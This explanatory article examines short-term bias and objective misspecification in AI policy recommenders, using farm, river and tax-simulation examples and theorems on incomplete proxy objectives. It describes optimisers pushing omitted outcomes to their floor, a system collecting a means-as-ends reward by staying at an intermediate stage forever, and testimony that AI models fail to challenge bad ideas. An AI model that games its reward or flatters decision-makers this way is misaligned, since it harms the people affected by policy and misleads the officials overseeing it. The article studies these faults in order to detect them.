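# Short-term bias in AI-generated policy recommendations: where it comes from and how to test for it

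## What AI policy recommendations are, and four ways they can mislead

An AI policy recommendation is an AI system's proposal for a public measure, or its ranking of several. The measure, or *policy*, may be a tax, a farm subsidy, a new road or a change to the rules for unemployment benefit. A *recommender* is any AI system that produces such recommendations, however it works.

Critics worry that AI recommenders favour policies with early, easily counted gains, such as growth or a bigger harvest, over policies whose effects come late, fall on the environment or reach people unequally. The evidence for this is strong for systems told to maximise a single number, and mixed for language models that officials ask for advice. A preference for early gains can be reasonable, as when a government has people to feed this winter and chooses the quick harvest. It becomes a bias when the recommender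 gives late effects less weight than the people responsible for the decision would if they knew about them.

### Three kinds of recommender

A prediction model estimates something about each person, household or place, and a programme uses the estimates to decide whom it reaches. Suppose an employment office has money to train 1,000 jobseekers and 10,000 apply. Statisticians fit a model to the records of past applicants and use it to estimate each new applicant's probability of being in work six months after the course. The office admits the 1,000 with the highest probabilities. The model's estimates therefore determine who gets the training, though few people would call the model a policy adviser. Under the six-month cutoff, which nobody may have debated, a job that ends in month seven counts for as much as one that lasts twenty years. Work at six months is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity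 that stands in for the one that matters, in this case lasting work.

An optimiser searches for the best policy inside a simulation. Engineers write a program that imitates an economy or a farm field, and they state an *objective*, the quantity that the optimiser has to make as large as possible. For a field, that might be the value of the crop minus the cost of water and fertiliser. The optimiser tries a watering schedule, the simulation returns the profit, and the optimiser alters the schedule and tries again, often many thousands of times. In a simulated economy, it might vary tax rates instead, while simulated workers respond by working more or less. Many optimisers use *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the simulation returns at each step. Reinforcement learning researchers call the end product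 a "policy", but *decision rule* is a clearer name when the subject is public policy.

A *large language model* (language model for short), such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a system trained on text that answers in text. An official might ask one how to cut nitrate in rivers and get back a list of options with one ranked first. Nobody has written down an objective for that answer. Its balance between next year and 2060 depends on the training text, the later training that shapes the model's replies, and the wording of the question. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes officials increasingly using language models to gather evidence and suggest measures. It also warns that a draft can rank some political principles above others without making the ranking explicit. If the official does not probe the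 draft, the minister may not learn that there was a trade-off.

The kinds can mix. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a language model acted as an optimiser. The prompt set out objectives, resource limits and "virtual stakeholders", which were descriptions of interested parties that the model could play. Each stakeholder assessed the current draft and suggested changes, the model kept the changes that improved the overall fit with the requirements, and the process repeated. The researchers tried this on a strategy against violent crime. They judged the result more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a plain request, but suitable only as a starting point for discussion. Future residents, such as people living in 2060, are represented in this kind of search only if someone includes them among the stakeholders.

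### What governments do with these systems in 2026

Much of the current use of AI in government does not involve recommending policy. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) describes a November paper for Irish ministers, which found that adoption was uneven across the public service and that staff used AI mainly to draft, summarise and process documents.

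The best-documented British tool, Consult, is of this sort. The Incubator for AI, a UK government team, built it to sort the public's responses to a consultation into themes. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. A fairer comparison in the publication's endnotes uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of labels match. On this measure Consult has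 a modest lead, scoring 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. Consult has since supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the UK government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing.

Consult sorts responses but does not propose policy; human experts wrote the water review's recommendations. However, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that once officials use such a filter for important decisions, it becomes part of the decision. For example, a warning about aquifers from a dozen of 50,000 respondents could easily disappear into a theme called "environment". There is also no neutral setting. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, applied four machine-reading methods to 63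 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods.

American agencies have gone further. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the federal office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Choosing which rules to rescind is a policy recommendation, and timing matters because the savings from rescinding a safety rule can begin at once, while the accident it would have prevented may be ten years away.

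Jason Furman started a lively debate about AI policy recommendations in October 2026. Furman is a Harvard economist who, under Barack Obama, chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president on economics. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, reports that if Furman had to choose between 20 staff members and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI systems. People would still have to attend meetings and talk to the press and Congress, but Furman said this was a fraction of the council's work. Furman (2026), in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, gives an example of what AI can do. He typed one sentence about the UK minimum wage into a system he had built and had a 90-page paper three hours later. The system can also start from a single word, in which case it picks the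 question too, and presumably the outcomes and years to study.

Other veterans of economic policy objected within days, and Irwin (2026) collected their replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Joe Biden, argued that its work is tailored to each situation and depends on gauging the people in the room. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council under Donald Trump, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because demand for the work rose.

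The reply most relevant to misleading advice came from Claudia Sahm, a former CEA and Federal Reserve economist. She wrote in Mint's *AI advising the White House?* that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to call them out. In her experience, staff economists call out bad ideas more often than political appointees because they have less to lose. This is testimony, and she offers no test of any model. But if she is right, a government that replaced the staff with AI and kept the chair would lose the people more likely to object to bad ideas. After the pushback, Furman softened his position to an "AI-intensive CEA with only a skeleton staff".

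### Four faults that people run together

People who call an AI recommendation short-termist may mean any of four different faults. They are worth separating because fixing one often doesn't fix another.

The *horizon*, the last point in time whose effects influence the recommendation, may be too short. Suppose a city compares a preschool programme with a tax rebate, and the recommender adds up benefits over five years. The total includes the rebate, which pays out in year one, but leaves out anything the children earn as adults, because they are only about nine when the count stops. Moving the end date to year 40 may reverse the ranking, even with every other number unchanged.

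A horizon can also fade gradually. Reinforcement learning usually uses a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the system multiplies reward for each further step into the future. With a factor of 0.9 and one step per year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 35% of its full value, and a benefit fifty years away for about half of one percent. Economists deliberately reduce the value of later effects in a similar way when they appraise policies, using a yearly percentage called the *discount rate*. A finance ministry normally has to defend its discount rate, whereas an engineer may have chosen the discount factor because it made training go smoothly.

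A recommendation can mislead because the objective leaves out a harm. For example, a port authority may ask an optimiser for the schedule that moves the most containers and get one that sends diesel lorries past a housing estate all night. The objective does not include asthma on the estate, so further searching will not reveal it. The harm starts in the first week, and extending the horizon to a hundred years would not change the schedule, so the problem is not short-termism. People confuse the two because many of the harms they forget to include, such as soil loss or a falling water table, happen to be slow.

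A policy's total benefit may not show who loses from it. Suppose a region closes forty village clinics and opens one large hospital. Survival improves on average, but the people who now live an hour from a doctor are worse off. The average would not reveal this even if it included every relevant effect over many years. A policy's *distributional effect* is how its gains and losses are divided among groups of people. Analysts can address it by reporting results for each group or by applying an *equity weight*, a multiplier that counts a unit of money for more when it goes to a poorer person.

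Finally, the recommender may predict the late effect wrongly. Suppose the employment office's course raises the share of people in work at six months, but only by helping them find jobs they would otherwise have found a year later. The recommender treats the early result as a *surrogate*, an early outcome used to predict a later one, and projects twenty years of higher earnings. The horizon is long and earnings are a sensible thing to count, but the forecast overstates the later benefits. Lengthening the horizon would increase the error, because more of the total would depend on the bad forecast. The natural check is a *backtest*, which tests the recommender on past cases using only the information available at the time.

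Furman says that AI analysis with fact-checking agents is "completely reliable" on facts. Even if he is right, a memo could pass that check and still have any of these faults. The five-year preschool comparison and the port's schedule contain no false statements, and nobody can yet check a forecast for year 20.

### The comparison with human governments

Human governments also favour early results. A minister who faces an election within four or five years has a reason to prefer a policy that shows results in three, and the official who drafts the options knows it. Showing that an AI recommender falls short of an ideal planner therefore proves little. The useful comparison is with the advice the same department would have produced without the AI.

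That advice can be poor. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes the British probation reform of 2014, which involved no AI. The Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them by results. It did this quickly and without a pilot, although data on reoffending take two years to arrive and cannot be traced to any one company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

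One reform cannot show how common such failures are. Gilbert also describes the opposite failure, in which policymakers choose a horizon so long that everyone responsible has moved on before anyone can judge the result. The case does suggest comparing the department and the recommender by giving both the same past decision and the same information, then seeing which comes closer to what happened.

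### Two farm programmes

An invented case can be used to try out the checks on a recommendation. A farming region can afford one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A subsidises pumping and fertiliser. It raises farm income for ten years and then lowers it, as groundwater falls and wells must go deeper. Programme B pays for soil and water conservation, which takes some land and labour out of production at first and raises income later. The figures are changes in the region's yearly farm income, in millions of euros, compared with no programme.

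| Years | A: pumping and fertiliser | B: soil and water conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +10 a year | −1 a year |
| 4 to 10 | +10 a year | +5 a year |
| 11 to 40 | −4 a year | +5 a year |

The amounts are adjusted for inflation but not yet discounted. They cover only farm income, so they exclude the value of the groundwater itself and do not show how the income is divided between large and small farms. They are also treated as certain, although at the start a ministry would have only a hydrologist's forecast of A's losses after year 10. An official who reviews the results at the end of year 3 will see three good years for A and three bad ones for B.

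## Check what the system was asked to maximise

An objective usually covers only a few of the outcomes that people care about. The others, such as the condition of rivers and soils or people's working hours, often depend on the same water, land, money or time. An optimiser can then raise its score by taking those resources away from outcomes the objective leaves out.

### A valley with one river

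Suppose a valley has 100 units of water a year to share between its fields and its river. For both uses, the first few units do far more good than the last few. For simplicity, assume the benefit of each use is the square root of the water it gets, and the valley's total benefit is the sum of the two. The fields now get 20 units and the river keeps 80. The valley's council asks an optimiser to maximise irrigation.

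| Water for the fields (the objective) | Water left in the river | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first 30 units the optimiser moves from the river to the fields are an improvement, because the fields were short of water and the river had plenty. The water is then evenly split, and each further unit moved does more harm than good. When the fields receive 80 units, the total benefit is back at its starting level. When they receive all 100, the river is dry and the total benefit is a quarter below its starting level, although the score is five times as high. A council that reviewed the results early would have seen only the improvement.

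### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern holds for a wide class of problems. It describes the state of the world with L numbers, called attributes, such as irrigation and river flow. People's true utility U rises with every attribute. The possible states are those where a constraint function C ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of what is available. Each attribute has a minimum value.

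The optimiser receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those J. It changes the world gradually, staying within the possible states, and eventually maximises the proxy.

Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. This follows because if an omitted attribute were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly and raise the score by spending the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, so the process would not yet have converged.

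Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, since the floor may be acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions for real harm. For any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy by any method will bring utility down to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

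A simpler set of conditions is enough to guarantee compactness. Each attribute's benefit per unit of resource must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. Total benefit and total resource use must each be the sum of separate amounts for each attribute, and more of any attribute must always use at least some minimum amount of resource. The valley meets all of these conditions. Its loss stops at a quarter only because the amount of water in a river cannot fall below zero, whereas public debt has no such natural limit.

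Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends videos. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can total at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, or 20 in total. An optimiser rewarded for only two ends with about 7.1 for each and nothing for the others, or 14.1 in total. In the simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever pair the designers rewarded.

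Economists have long studied the human version of this, the principal-agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this problem to AI objectives.

### When an omission does no harm

The theorem has real exceptions, and an official who finds an omission should check for them before rejecting the advice.

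People may be willing to trade one outcome for another at a constant rate. If people in the valley valued a unit of irrigation at twice a unit of river flow, however little flow was left, draining the river for irrigation would keep raising utility until it was dry. People might well trade off two brands of school computer this way, but few do so with drinking water.

A high floor also prevents the damage. If the law requires the river to keep 40 units, the optimiser gives the fields 60. Total benefit is then 14.07, almost the best possible, even though the objective still leaves out the river.

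An optimiser could instead hold every omitted attribute constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that gains in a suitable proxy are then real gains. This is hard to do in practice because the list of omitted attributes is long and nobody knows all of it.

Finally, people can keep changing the objective to reward whichever attributes currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource. In the valley, that means rewarding irrigation until the split is even and then switching the optimiser off. The guarantee holds only if the optimiser never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A finance ministry that reviews a tax every year may meet the second condition, but a government that approves a dam decides only once, so it can't adjust the objective along the way.

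Another exception occurs when the starting point is wasteful, as it often is in practice. A single change can then improve both the rewarded outcomes and the omitted ones.

### Fertiliser with and without a penalty for pollution

For example, heavy rain can wash nitrate from nitrogen fertiliser out of the root zone, a process researchers call leaching. The farmer loses fertiliser, and the nitrate pollutes rivers and lakes.

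In *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained optimisers to grow maize in a widely used crop simulator. Each day the optimiser chose one of five amounts of nitrogen, from 0 to 160 kg per hectare, and one of five amounts of water. Its reward was the value of the harvest minus the cost of nitrogen and water. One version of the reward also subtracted 5 points for every kilogram of nitrate leached. The table compares the results for Florida, in kilograms per hectare, with those of the schedule from a local guide for farmers.

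| Objective | Nitrogen applied | Nitrate leached | Maize yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (local guide) | 360 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Profit | 200 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Yield minus costs and a leaching penalty | 200 | 39 | 10,926 |
| Profit, with nitrogen at double the price | 160 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Profit, with nitrogen free | 19,920 | 6,205 | 10,865 |

The optimiser trained to maximise only profit still cut leaching by more than four-fifths. The farmer has paid for the nitrogen that washes away, so the guide's schedule wasted money as well as causing pollution. Adding the penalty changed almost nothing. Leaching was 3 kg higher with it, but that is probably a training accident, because the profit schedule scores slightly better than the penalised one even under the penalised objective (1,673 against 1,651).

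In the last row, where nitrogen was free and leaching still unpenalised, the optimiser applied about a hundred times as much nitrogen as before, and leaching rose more than 170-fold. The harvest was only 13 kg, or about 0.1%, larger than under the profit schedule. The price of fertiliser had been limiting nitrogen use, and therefore leaching.

No farmer would spread 20 tonnes of nitrogen on a hectare, and Tao and colleagues present free nitrogen as an extreme case. They also used only one year's weather at each site and evaluated one trained schedule per objective. The result still matters for Programme A, the fertiliser subsidy in the invented farming region, because the subsidy lowers the price that made the profit objective safe. A recommender could pass a test at market prices, then give harmful advice once its own recommendation had changed those prices.

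Other crop studies treat the pollution differently. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) argues for maximising profit instead of yield, because yield flattens out while fertiliser keeps costing money. Its profit formula includes the cost of nitrogen but has no term for leaching. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (2022) penalises leaching directly and adds a penalty when total nitrogen passes a threshold. *To Measure or Not* (2025), a winter wheat study, subtracts 2 kg of yield from the score for each kilogram of nitrogen and notes that Dutch law limits how much farmers may apply. All of these systems could be labelled "AI for efficient fertiliser use", and someone who read only that label would not know how each one accounts for pollution.

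### Why the winning option looks too good

Even with a complete objective, an optimiser compares estimates that contain errors. The top-scoring option is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable, so its estimate is biased upwards as a prediction of what it will deliver. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it formally.

Suppose ten policies would each bring exactly €100 million, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of €10 million. The highest estimate will average about €115 million. If the optimiser searches a thousand such policies, the highest will average about €132 million, even though the policies are no better, because there are more chances for a large overestimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces this bias to Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average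 of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates.

This doesn't show that the optimiser chose badly. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes the overestimate from regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one available. Regret depends only on which option the optimiser picked, not on the benefit it predicted. An official may therefore accept a ranking while doubting the predicted benefit. The prediction still matters when the money could instead be spent on something outside the comparison.

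More data would shrink the errors in the ten-policy example, but it does not always help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with unlimited data. An outcome climbs steadily with the dose of a treatment, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then collapses to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to the data is very accurate across most doses, with a typical error of about 6 points. But the optimiser picks the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is zero. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unusual, but argue that there are many more places where errors can occur when decisions depend on many characteristics at once. If no one has tried a policy, a model has little data to correct its errors about it.

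Bastani and colleagues also built a realistic test around refugee resettlement. American agencies assign refugees to cities and often record whether each person has a job after 90 days, because few other signs of welfare are easy to track so soon. Two research teams had proposed choosing the cities with prediction models, and estimated that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees and 43 locations so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a prediction model to estimate how people would have fared elsewhere, still produced an estimated gain of around 60%.

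The original gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams estimated its gains again without relying on the prediction model. The new method uses only refugees whose actual city happened to match the recommended one, and gives more weight to unlikely matches. It is unbiased if the original assignment was random with known probabilities, but the estimates are noisy because few people match when there are 43 locations.

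The faulty method is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 of those used the same model that they had used to choose it.

### Changing the objective in a simulated economy

Researchers had an early chance to see how much the objective matters when they used AI to design taxes. Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which workers learn to earn as much as they can after tax while a planner learns to set the taxes. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first paper on it, scored tax systems by multiplying measures of equality and productivity. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the next best system, which came from a standard economic formula. Compared with having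 no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

Those figures amount to a gain of about 31% on the combined score. But the untaxed economy ranks first on productivity alone, because every tax system in the simulation reduced output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), discussing the version that Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, also points out that the ranking depends on the welfare formula. The ranking also depends on workers responding only in ways the simulation allows, so it might change if they could move money abroad.

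In *Economic World Model* (2026), Mi, Ming and colleagues changed the objective of a language model. They built a simulation of the US economy with households, firms, a bank and a government. They trained a neural network on a household survey to model how people adjust their spending and working hours, and tuned the rest of the simulation to national data for 2015 to 2019. They then asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 language model, to set tax or pension rules in a simulated economy that ran from 2014 to 2025.

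The language model chose the rules either unaided or with the simulator. With the simulator, it proposed several candidates, received the simulated consequences of each and picked one. The researchers ran both versions with the same five random seeds, so each pair of runs had the same chance events. Every percentage below compares the aided model with the unaided one under the same objective.

| Objective | Rules the aided model chose | Result against the unaided model |
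|---|---|---|
| GDP, through taxes | Lower and less progressive income tax | GDP in 2025 up 8.89%, hours worked up 13.29% |
| GDP, through pensions | Later retirement and, from 2017, generally lower contributions | GDP in 2025 up 2.05%, hours up 3.10% |
| Social welfare, through taxes | Higher and more progressive income tax | Final-year welfare up 34.40%, GDP down 11.11%, hours down 12.39% |
| Pension fund, through pensions | Mean contribution rate of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | Fund in 2025 up 87.11%, GDP down 2.47%, hours down 3.41% |

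In the first row, lower taxes raised take-home income from 2015. People worked more from 2016, firms produced more, and spending rose in 2017. The researchers repeated the GDP runs with an epidemic in 2020 that cut working hours to 88% of what people had planned and reduced productivity. The advantage grew slightly, to 10.29% of GDP for taxes and 2.69% for pensions.

The tax results are the most informative because giving the model a simulator made it better at pursuing either objective, which lowered taxes under one and raised them under the other. The better a recommender is at optimising, the more the choice of objective matters. However, the results do not show how far apart the two tax schedules were, because each was compared with a separate baseline without the simulator.

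Part of the conflict may come from how the objectives treat work. In the paper's household model, utility rises with consumption and falls with hours worked, so a shorter working week can raise welfare while lowering GDP. An official told only that GDP fell 11%, or only that welfare rose 34%, would have too little information to decide well, even though each figure is accurate.

The exact percentages are much less reliable than the direction of the results. The simulator's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and capital, but it failed to forecast the 2020 downturn. When the researchers manually imposed a fall in working hours, the simulator reproduced the direction of the slump and of the 2021 rebound.

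Forecasting a year under existing taxes is also easier than predicting what would happen under taxes the country never had. Those predictions can't be checked against observed outcomes, so Mi and colleagues compared the simulator with an established economic model from 1999. In a test of heavy early government borrowing, consumption rose and investment fell in both models. But output rose by 0.098% in the simulator and fell by 0.489% in the older model. The researchers say the comparison cannot settle which is right.

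The GDP result depends mainly on people working more when taxes fall, which the simulation models poorly. In the survey, 24.1% of people reported no working hours, but the network predicted no hours for only 7.0%. Its error in predicting how an individual's hours change was 94% of the spread in those changes, compared with about 100% for predicting the average change for everyone.

The aided model's results are also subject to a winner's curse. The model tested its candidate policies in the same simulator that later scored them, so an error in the simulator could both get a policy chosen and inflate its score. Using different random seeds does not remove this bias, because all five runs share the simulator's errors. A second simulator built by other people, ideally on different assumptions about work, would give a fairer score.

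### How to run the objective-swap test

These experiments suggest a check that an official can make without understanding the optimiser's code. The official first lists outcomes, before anyone looks at the objective. A good way to do this is to take each resource the recommended policy uses and ask who or what else depends on it. For Programme A, groundwater adds household wells, wetlands and future harvests to the list, and fertiliser adds drinking water.

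The official then marks each outcome as rewarded if it changes the score, constrained if the optimiser must keep it within a limit, or absent if neither applies. An outcome can be absent even if the accompanying report discusses it at length. Suppose a recommender has chosen Programme A because it maximises farm income over ten years.

| Outcome | Status |
|---|---|
| Farm income in years 1 to 10 | Rewarded |
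| Fertiliser use | Rewarded through its cost, which the subsidy lowers |
| Nitrate in drinking water | Constrained, if the model includes the legal limit |
| Groundwater remaining after year 10 | Absent |
| Division of income between large and small farms | Absent |

Some rewarded outcomes are only proxies. For example, a health programme may use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. The official should write down both the proxy and what it stands for, because the system will maximise the proxy.

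Next, the official changes the objective, keeps everything else fixed and runs the recommender again. The most useful new objectives reward an outcome that the original left out and that competes with one it rewarded. With a language model, the official can ask for the policy that best protects the region's wells, given the same facts and budget. Answers can vary, so each version needs several runs.

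If the advice changes with the objective, the recommendation was partly a choice of values, and someone accountable should make that choice. If the advice stays the same, the policy may be good under both objectives, like the profit schedule in Florida, or the optimiser may have failed to find the best answer to the new objective. The simulator may also leave out the outcome. The equations in *Economic World Model*, for instance, have no term for pollution or natural resources, so changing the objective could not reveal a conflict between GDP and clean rivers. An unchanged answer is reassuring only if the simulated outcome changes when the official tries different policies.

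### Weights, limits and lists of trade-offs

An official who knows that an outcome is missing can include it in several ways. To illustrate them, we can use the ten-year income totals for the two farm programmes, €100 million for A and €32 million for B, and add two invented alternatives. C pays for efficient drip irrigation, and D splits the budget between A and B. The groundwater figures are also invented.

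| Programme | Farm income over ten years (€ million) | Extra groundwater used (million cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| A: pumping and fertiliser | 100 | 200 |
| B: soil and water conservation | 32 | 0 |
| C: drip irrigation | 80 | 60 |
| D: half A, half B | 66 | 100 |

A weighted sum puts a price on groundwater and subtracts its cost from income. Option A scores highest below about 14 cents per cubic metre, C between 14 and 80 cents, and B above 80 cents. The region therefore only has to agree on which range the price falls in, because disagreement within a range would not change the decision.

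A fixed weight can still be dangerous when nothing else limits the optimiser. In the valley, if the council adds the river to the objective with a weight of 1 per unit, against 1.1 for irrigation, the optimiser still drains the river completely, because each unit of water moved to irrigation gains 0.1. To prevent this, the weight has to rise as the river shrinks.

A weighted sum can also go wrong by rewarding a means alongside the end it serves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a large reward for reaching a goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for each step spent at a useful stage on the way to the goal, the system gets more reward by staying at that stage forever. Similarly, an employment service that received a few points for each week of training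 and many for each job could end up keeping people in training.

A minimum standard avoids the need for a price. If the region allows at most 100 million cubic metres of extra pumping, A is ruled out and C has the highest income of the remaining options. Standards suit outcomes that people refuse to trade away, such as safe drinking water. Their weakness, which follows from the first theorem, is that an optimiser will tend to push an unrewarded outcome to its limit. An official should therefore set the limit at a level that would be acceptable as the final result, with some margin for measurement error.

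The remaining approach is to remove any option that another beats on every count and show the rest to whoever must decide. Here C earns more than D and uses less water, so D is removed and A, B and C remain. This approach can keep compromises that a weighted sum would exclude. If C earned €50 million and used 80 million cubic metres, no fixed price for water would make it the best option, even though neither A nor B would beat it on both counts.

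The list gets too long when there are many outcomes, because with ten, almost every option is best at something. A ministry can keep it short by applying legal limits first and using market prices for ordinary costs such as fuel and labour. The minister then sees the few options that differ on the outcomes people disagree about.

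## Check how far ahead the system looks

An objective can include the right outcomes but count only their early years. The optimiser that chose Programme A counted farm income, which matters to the region, but stopped counting after year 10, just before the losses begin. Later years can also be neglected in less visible ways. A discount factor may give them little weight, the records may end too early to include them, or people may rate the advice before its consequences appear.

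### The discount factor

A reinforcement learning system tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. If every reward were 1, the sum would be 1/(1 − γ). This is called the *effective horizon*, the number of undiscounted steps that would add up to the same total.

| Yearly discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 years away | 30 years away | 50 years away |
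|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 years | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 90% | 74% | 61% |

Outcomes beyond the effective horizon still count, but their weight shrinks gradually. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the first ten years. However, no single late year counts for much, and a loss 30 years away would have to be about 24 times as large as a gain today to cancel it.

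The discount factor applies to each step, and a step may be much shorter than a year. If an optimiser decides on water and fertiliser every day, a factor of 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of 100 days, and a reward one year away keeps less than 3% of its value. To match a yearly factor of 0.99, the daily factor would need to be about 0.99997. An official who is told that the factor is 0.99 should therefore ask how long a step is.

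How much later years ought to count is partly an ethical question, separate from what makes training work.

### Why a short horizon can give better decisions

Engineers sometimes have a good reason to set the discount factor low. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation factor, which expresses how much the future really matters, from the guidance factor, which the system uses when it plans. When a system has learned its model of the world from little data, a guidance factor lower than the evaluation factor can produce a better decision rule, even when the rule is judged by the evaluation factor.

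This is partly because errors build up. If a model overstates a region's growth by half a percentage point a year, its forecast of output is about 2.5% too high after five years and 22% after forty.

Jiang and colleagues put more emphasis on overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. When the guidance factor is zero, only the rule that always takes the largest immediate reward can be best. As the factor rises, more rules could be best, depending on how the world responds to each action. In a problem with ten possible situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 decision rules could be best once the factor is close enough to 1. The winner's curse gets worse as the number of rules that could be best grows.

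They prove a limit on the resulting loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SKM/δ) / 2n]

R is the largest possible reward in one step, γₑ is the evaluation factor and γ is the guidance factor. There are S situations, K actions and M decision rules that could be best at γ, and the data contain n observations of each action in each situation. The part before the plus sign is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which is zero when γ equals γₑ. The rest is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

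Suppose γₑ is 0.99. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 increases the possible loss due to neglecting later rewards from zero to as much as 90R, when the maximum total reward is 100R. It also cuts the multiplier on model error from 20,000R to 200R. These worst-case figures are usually far too pessimistic, but they show why the best γ rises as data accumulate.

Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations, two actions and an evaluation factor of 0.99. The system learned from between 5 and 50 short recordings. On average, the best guidance factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the system got more data. They found a similar pattern on a planning benchmark where the simulator was accurate but the system could try only a limited number of paths through it. A short horizon can therefore also help when computing is limited.

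These random problems probably understate the harm a short horizon can do. Each action could lead to only five of the ten situations, chosen at random, so the effects of any single choice would soon fade. In an aquifer, by contrast, the effects of each year's pumping carry over into the next. When late losses reverse early gains, neglecting the later years does much more harm.

### What happens with fixed records

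Most governments can't try out thousands of policies to see what happens, so their systems have to learn from existing records, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated robots to study how the discount factor affects this kind of learning.

In one test, a method learned to make a simulated robot walk from 50 recordings of moderate quality. Shortening the horizon by lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced its score from 62.0 to 52.2, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100. Hu and colleagues then added 100 recordings of random movement. The score fell to 2.1 with a factor of 0.99, but only to 46.6 with 0.95. On another simulated robot, lowering the factor made little difference either way.

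Hu and colleagues also prove that a system with a lower discount factor plans pessimistically, as if each step carried a fixed chance of the world jumping to its worst possible state. Cutting a yearly factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to assuming a 9% chance of such a jump each year. A water ministry would want a different kind of caution, because this imagined disaster strikes whatever the ministry does and so makes saving groundwater for year 30 seem hardly worthwhile.

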